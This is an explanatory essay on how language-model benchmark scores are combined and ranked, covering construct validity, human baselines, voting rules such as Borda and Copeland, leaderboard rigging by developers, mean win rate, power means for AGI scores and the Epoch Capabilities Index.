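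### Newer benchmarks and standards

Many of these weaknesses persist in later benchmarks. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, while 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity and 32.4% included a human baseline for comparison. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (0.524, where 1 is perfect agreement).

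Bean and colleagues also found that 61.2% of the benchmarks set out to measure an ability with several components. They recommend measuring each component separately, which would give readers more than the average. Another check is whether a benchmark's scores agree with those of benchmarks for similar abilities and differ from those for unrelated ones. Only 35.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with similar ones. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 AI benchmarks.

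Standards for human baselines have become more specific. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, developers who use a human baseline state how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. They also describe the test conditions and any differences from the AI's test. If they summarise the human results by anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model, they have to justify it. SuperGLUE's use of majority votes would probably have needed justification.

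*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts built around tasks that people find easy. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

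Part of that drop is arithmetic. If a system is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The same is true of a person, so a fair comparison must hold people to the same rule. The choice of prompts also matters, as it did for SuperGLUE. Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that are simple for people and on which a leading model's failure would be surprising, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail at everyday tasks generally.

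The geometric mean, which Shavrina and Malykh recommended, has a clear use under a consistency rule like this one. If errors are independent, the chance of getting all four answers right is the product of the four success rates, and ranking systems by that product gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean. It would therefore suit a job with several steps that fails if any one of them goes wrong.

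## Experiments with other ranking rules

Every kind of mean uses the size of the scores, so one big win can cancel several narrow defeats, and the metric chosen for a task can affect the ranking. A voting rule uses only the order in which systems finish on each task. Rofin and colleagues borrowed such rules from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They treat the tasks as voters and the systems as candidates, and illustrate this with four systems, A to D, on five tasks.

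| Place | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | B | C | D | B | B |
| 3 | C | D | C | D | C |
| 4 | D | B | A | A | A |

Under the plurality rule, a system gets a point for each task on which it comes first. System A wins with two points, and the others have one each.

The Borda rule gives a system one point for every rival it beats on a task, so first place here is worth 3 points and last place 0. B wins with 9, followed by C with 8, D with 7 and A with 6.

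The threshold rule favors the system that comes last least often. It breaks ties by counting second-to-last places, then third-to-last places, and so on. C wins because it never comes last.

The Copeland rule compares the systems in pairs. The system that does better on more tasks wins the pair, and a system's score is its wins minus its losses. B beats each rival by three tasks to two and scores 3, while C scores 1, D −1 and A −3.

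A therefore wins under plurality although it loses to every other system head to head. The results differ because the rules reward different things. Plurality suits someone who wants the best system for particular tasks, and the threshold rule suits someone who wants to avoid a very bad result. Rofin and colleagues also use the Dowdall rule, a compromise between plurality and Borda that gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Here A and B tie with 2.75 points each.

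### Humans under voting rules

Rofin and colleagues applied these rules to the GLUE and SuperGLUE leaderboards, counting humans as a system. On GLUE, humans rank 15th by the arithmetic mean but second by plurality and Dowdall, with as many points as the leader under plurality. They tie with two models for fourth under Copeland and are outside the top seven under Borda. On SuperGLUE, they rank fourth by both the arithmetic mean and Borda, and first by Copeland, plurality and Dowdall.

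Humans gain because they have the best score on several tasks and lose badly on a few, and voting rules ignore the size of a loss. DeBERTa's higher average on SuperGLUE, for example, no longer helps it, because humans beat it on five tasks and lose on three. The Copeland result is stronger still, because humans score 20 against 21 rivals, which is possible only with 20 wins and one tie. The tie must be with ERNIE, because Rofin and colleagues' results show that no system beats ERNIE head to head either.

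The 2021 claim that models had not overtaken humans on SuperGLUE therefore has some support, though on a different basis from the one Shavrina and Malykh gave. This support doesn't depend on the diagnostic sets, but it does depend on counting a tiny lead as a full vote. Two of the five human wins over DeBERTa, on RTE and WiC, are within the margin of error. If one of them went the other way, the vote would be tied 4–4, and if both did, DeBERTa would win 5–3. Voting makes the uncertainty in the human scores matter more, at least in close contests.

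Voting rules are more clearly useful when the criteria have no common scale, since accuracy and kilowatt-hours, for example, can't sensibly be averaged. Rofin and colleagues compared seven smaller language models on GLUE performance, computational efficiency and social bias. DeBERTa had the best average performance. With weights of 0.4 for performance and 0.3 for each of the other criteria, the Borda rule put DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, first. When they instead ranked the models within each criterion and then combined those rankings using Borda with the same weights, ALBERT won. The benchmark designer's choices can therefore still decide the winner under voting rules.

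Rules that compare systems in pairs can also handle missing scores, such as the human score for sentence retrieval on XTREME, because they skip any task on which either system has no score. On VALUE, a benchmark for understanding video, humans have scores on only about half of the 11 tasks, but they beat every model head to head.

### Ties and third systems

Voting rules often leave systems tied. Rofin and colleagues counted 25 ties among the 30 systems on GLUE under plurality, mostly because a system that never comes first gets no points. They counted 17 among the 22 systems on SuperGLUE. Borda and Dowdall produced almost no ties, and Copeland produced six on GLUE and two on SuperGLUE.

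A more awkward problem is that the order of two systems can depend on a third, even when their own scores stay the same. In the toy example, if only A and B compete under plurality, B wins by three tasks to two. When C enters, it takes task 4 from B, and A and B tie. When D enters, it takes task 5 from B, and A comes first.

To see how often this happens, Rofin and colleagues started with two random systems, added the others one at a time and counted how often the order of the original two changed. They repeated this 50 times. The averages were:

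| Rule | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or geometric mean | 0 | 0 |
| Copeland | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Plurality | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Borda | 8.0 | 5.4 |
| Dowdall | 9.1 | 4.2 |

No voting rule can remove the problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem covers rules that turn any set of rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous preferences and never lets a third candidate affect the order of two others, then a single voter dictates the result. The theorem does not apply to means, because they use the size of the scores, but this again raises the question of whether a point on one task is worth a point on another.

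### Rigging a leaderboard

Developers have commercial reasons to want first place, and a dishonest one could train a model on the test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a given model first. It treats this as bribery in an election, with each task as a voter.

They paid particular attention to mean win rate. A model's win rate on a task is the share of models, itself included, that it equals or beats, and the mean win rate is the average over tasks. If no two models tie on a task, a model with $b$ Borda points among $n$ models has a win rate of $(b+1)/n$, so mean win rate and the Borda count give the same ranking.

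For the arithmetic mean, the best way to cheat is simple. Suppose there are $m$ tasks and the model's average is $\Delta$ below the leader's. Let $G_{(1)}, G_{(2)}, \dots$ be the gains available on each task, from largest to smallest. The developer needs the smallest $k$ for which

$$G_{(1)} + G_{(2)} + \cdots + G_{(k)} \geq m\Delta$$

The model's weakest tasks come first, because they offer the most room for improvement. Mean win rate makes the calculation harder, because the model must overtake every rival with the same selection of tasks. Gordienko and colleagues proved this problem NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. They still solved it exactly for both benchmarks they studied, so its difficulty offers little protection in practice. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard of 24 reasoning tasks. The table shows how many tasks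 the median model would need.

| Benchmark | Models | Tasks | Arithmetic mean | Median score | Pairwise majority | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 22 | 57 | 16 | 23 | 29 | 44.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 4,507 | 24 | 13 | 12 | 12 | 22 |

Under pairwise majority, the winner has to equal or beat each rival on at least half of the tasks.

One reason mean win rate is so much harder to rig is that a leader can be close to the maximum win rate while its accuracy is still far from 100%. In an invented example, a model scores 50 on every task and the leader averages 75. Training on a task adds 50 points there, so the model can match the leader by training on half of the tasks. But if a score of 50 beats half of the field and the leader has a mean win rate of 95%, the model has to make up 45 percentage points. It again gains at most about 50 per task, so it has to train on nine-tenths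 of the tasks.

The calculation assumes that training on a task raises the model's score on it to 100% and does no harm elsewhere. Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that this favors the cheater. It probably also exaggerates the difference between the rules, because every extra point on a task raises a model's arithmetic mean, but once the model has passed its rivals on that task, further points don't raise its mean win rate.

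The medians also describe middling models, whose developers are unlikely to try to rig the ranking to reach first place. The results are less clear for models that could get there with five tasks or fewer. On MMLU, these make up 14% of the field under the arithmetic mean (three models) and 5% under mean win rate (one model), counting the model already in first place. On BIG-Bench Hard, the shares are 0.98% and 0.49%, but pairwise majority does better than both, at 0.33%. Mean win rate is therefore not always the best defense against the developers with the most to gain.

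Developers can also gain an advantage without training on test data. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies with more public models on Chatbot Arena tend to have a higher best score. Part of this could be luck, since the best of many noisy scores is likely to be too high.

Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, a framework for testing models on many benchmarks, is the most prominent user of mean win rate but has dropped it on newer leaderboards. HELM first adopted mean win rate because its tests use metrics with different scales. In 2025, its HELM Capabilities leaderboard used the mean score instead. Gordienko and colleagues report that the HELM team switched because mean win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small variations in scores. If 20 models are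 within one point of each other on a task, a gain of one point could move a model from the bottom of that group to the top, but would hardly change its mean score.

The change was still in place in December 2025, when Stanford CRFM published *HELM Arabic*, a leaderboard that also reports mean scores. HELM went into maintenance mode in June 2026.

HELM's reasons seem stronger than the argument that mean win rate defends against cheating. An unstable ranking affects every reader whenever a new model is added. Cheating is also a serious problem, but a ranking rule can only make it take more work, and leaderboards can fight it in other ways, such as using secret or fresh questions.

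### Means for uneven abilities

The geometric mean also appears in Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), where it makes far more difference than on GLUE or SuperGLUE. The paper starts from an earlier proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for measuring artificial general intelligence (AGI), which scores a model on ten abilities, such as mathematics, visual processing and speed, and takes the arithmetic mean. A score of 100% represents a well-educated adult. Fourati objects that the arithmetic mean lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. On this view, a system that cannot remember anything new is not generally intelligent, however good it is at mathematics.

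Fourati's alternative uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent $p$:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^p + s_2^p + \cdots + s_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

The power mean $M_p$ is the arithmetic mean when $p = 1$ and the harmonic mean when $p = -1$, and it approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0. Lower values of $p$ give more weight to weak abilities. To avoid choosing one value, Fourati averages $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1.

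GPT-5 gets 58% by the arithmetic mean, 16% by the geometric mean and 24% by the average over the family. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025 and has since replaced it, so these figures are of little use for judging current models, but they show how the method behaves.

GPT-5 scored zero on one of the ten abilities, storing new information in long-term memory, so a true geometric mean would be zero. Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number, and the published geometric mean of 16% corresponds to a floor of 0.0001%. A floor of 1% would be just as defensible, since no memory test can distinguish 0.0001% from 1%. The higher floor would raise the geometric mean to about 39% and the average over the family from 24% to about 36%. With ten abilities, multiplying the floor by 10,000 multiplies the geometric mean by the tenth root of 10,000, or about 2.5.

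Fourati also simulated a future model with GPT-5's other scores and 30% on memory storage. The arithmetic mean rises by 3 points, but the geometric mean jumps from 16% to about 55%. Some of that jump is by design, because the measure rewards fixing the worst weakness, but much of it comes from the arbitrary starting point.

As outside support, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, where versions of the model scored 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, because the 24% and the ARC-AGI-2 scores measure different things and would not have been close with a different floor. Fourati's objection to the arithmetic mean is still reasonable, but he could make the same point without a floor by listing the ten scores.

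### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Some current indices don't average scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, although few models have been tested on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Its data included 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. A simple average over such data would favor models tested on easy benchmarks.

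Their solution is to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties at the same time. The predicted score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ controls how sharply scores rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the values that bring the predictions closest to the actual scores. Because only differences between capability and difficulty matter, Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

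On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, but about 1% and 50% on an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 4. The same difference in capability can produce a small or a large gap in scores, depending on the benchmark. Reporting error rates instead of accuracies can change a ranking based on the geometric mean, but it would not change this one, because the formula treats right and wrong answers symmetrically.

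The method is related to item response theory, which designers of school and psychological tests use to estimate ability from answers to individual questions. When every model answers the same questions, the simplest version of that theory ranks them exactly as their average scores do, as Stanford CRFM reported in June 2025. The approach is more useful when models take different tests, and it also allows comparisons over long periods. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year from March 2023, and that no later model has led for much more than three months.

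The index still reduces each model to one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. For a user who cares mainly about code or images, the scores on those benchmarks are more useful than the index.

The choice of benchmarks matters here too. Ho and colleagues say that theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also say that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They suggest fitting the formula to individual questions instead, but many benchmarks have only overall scores available.
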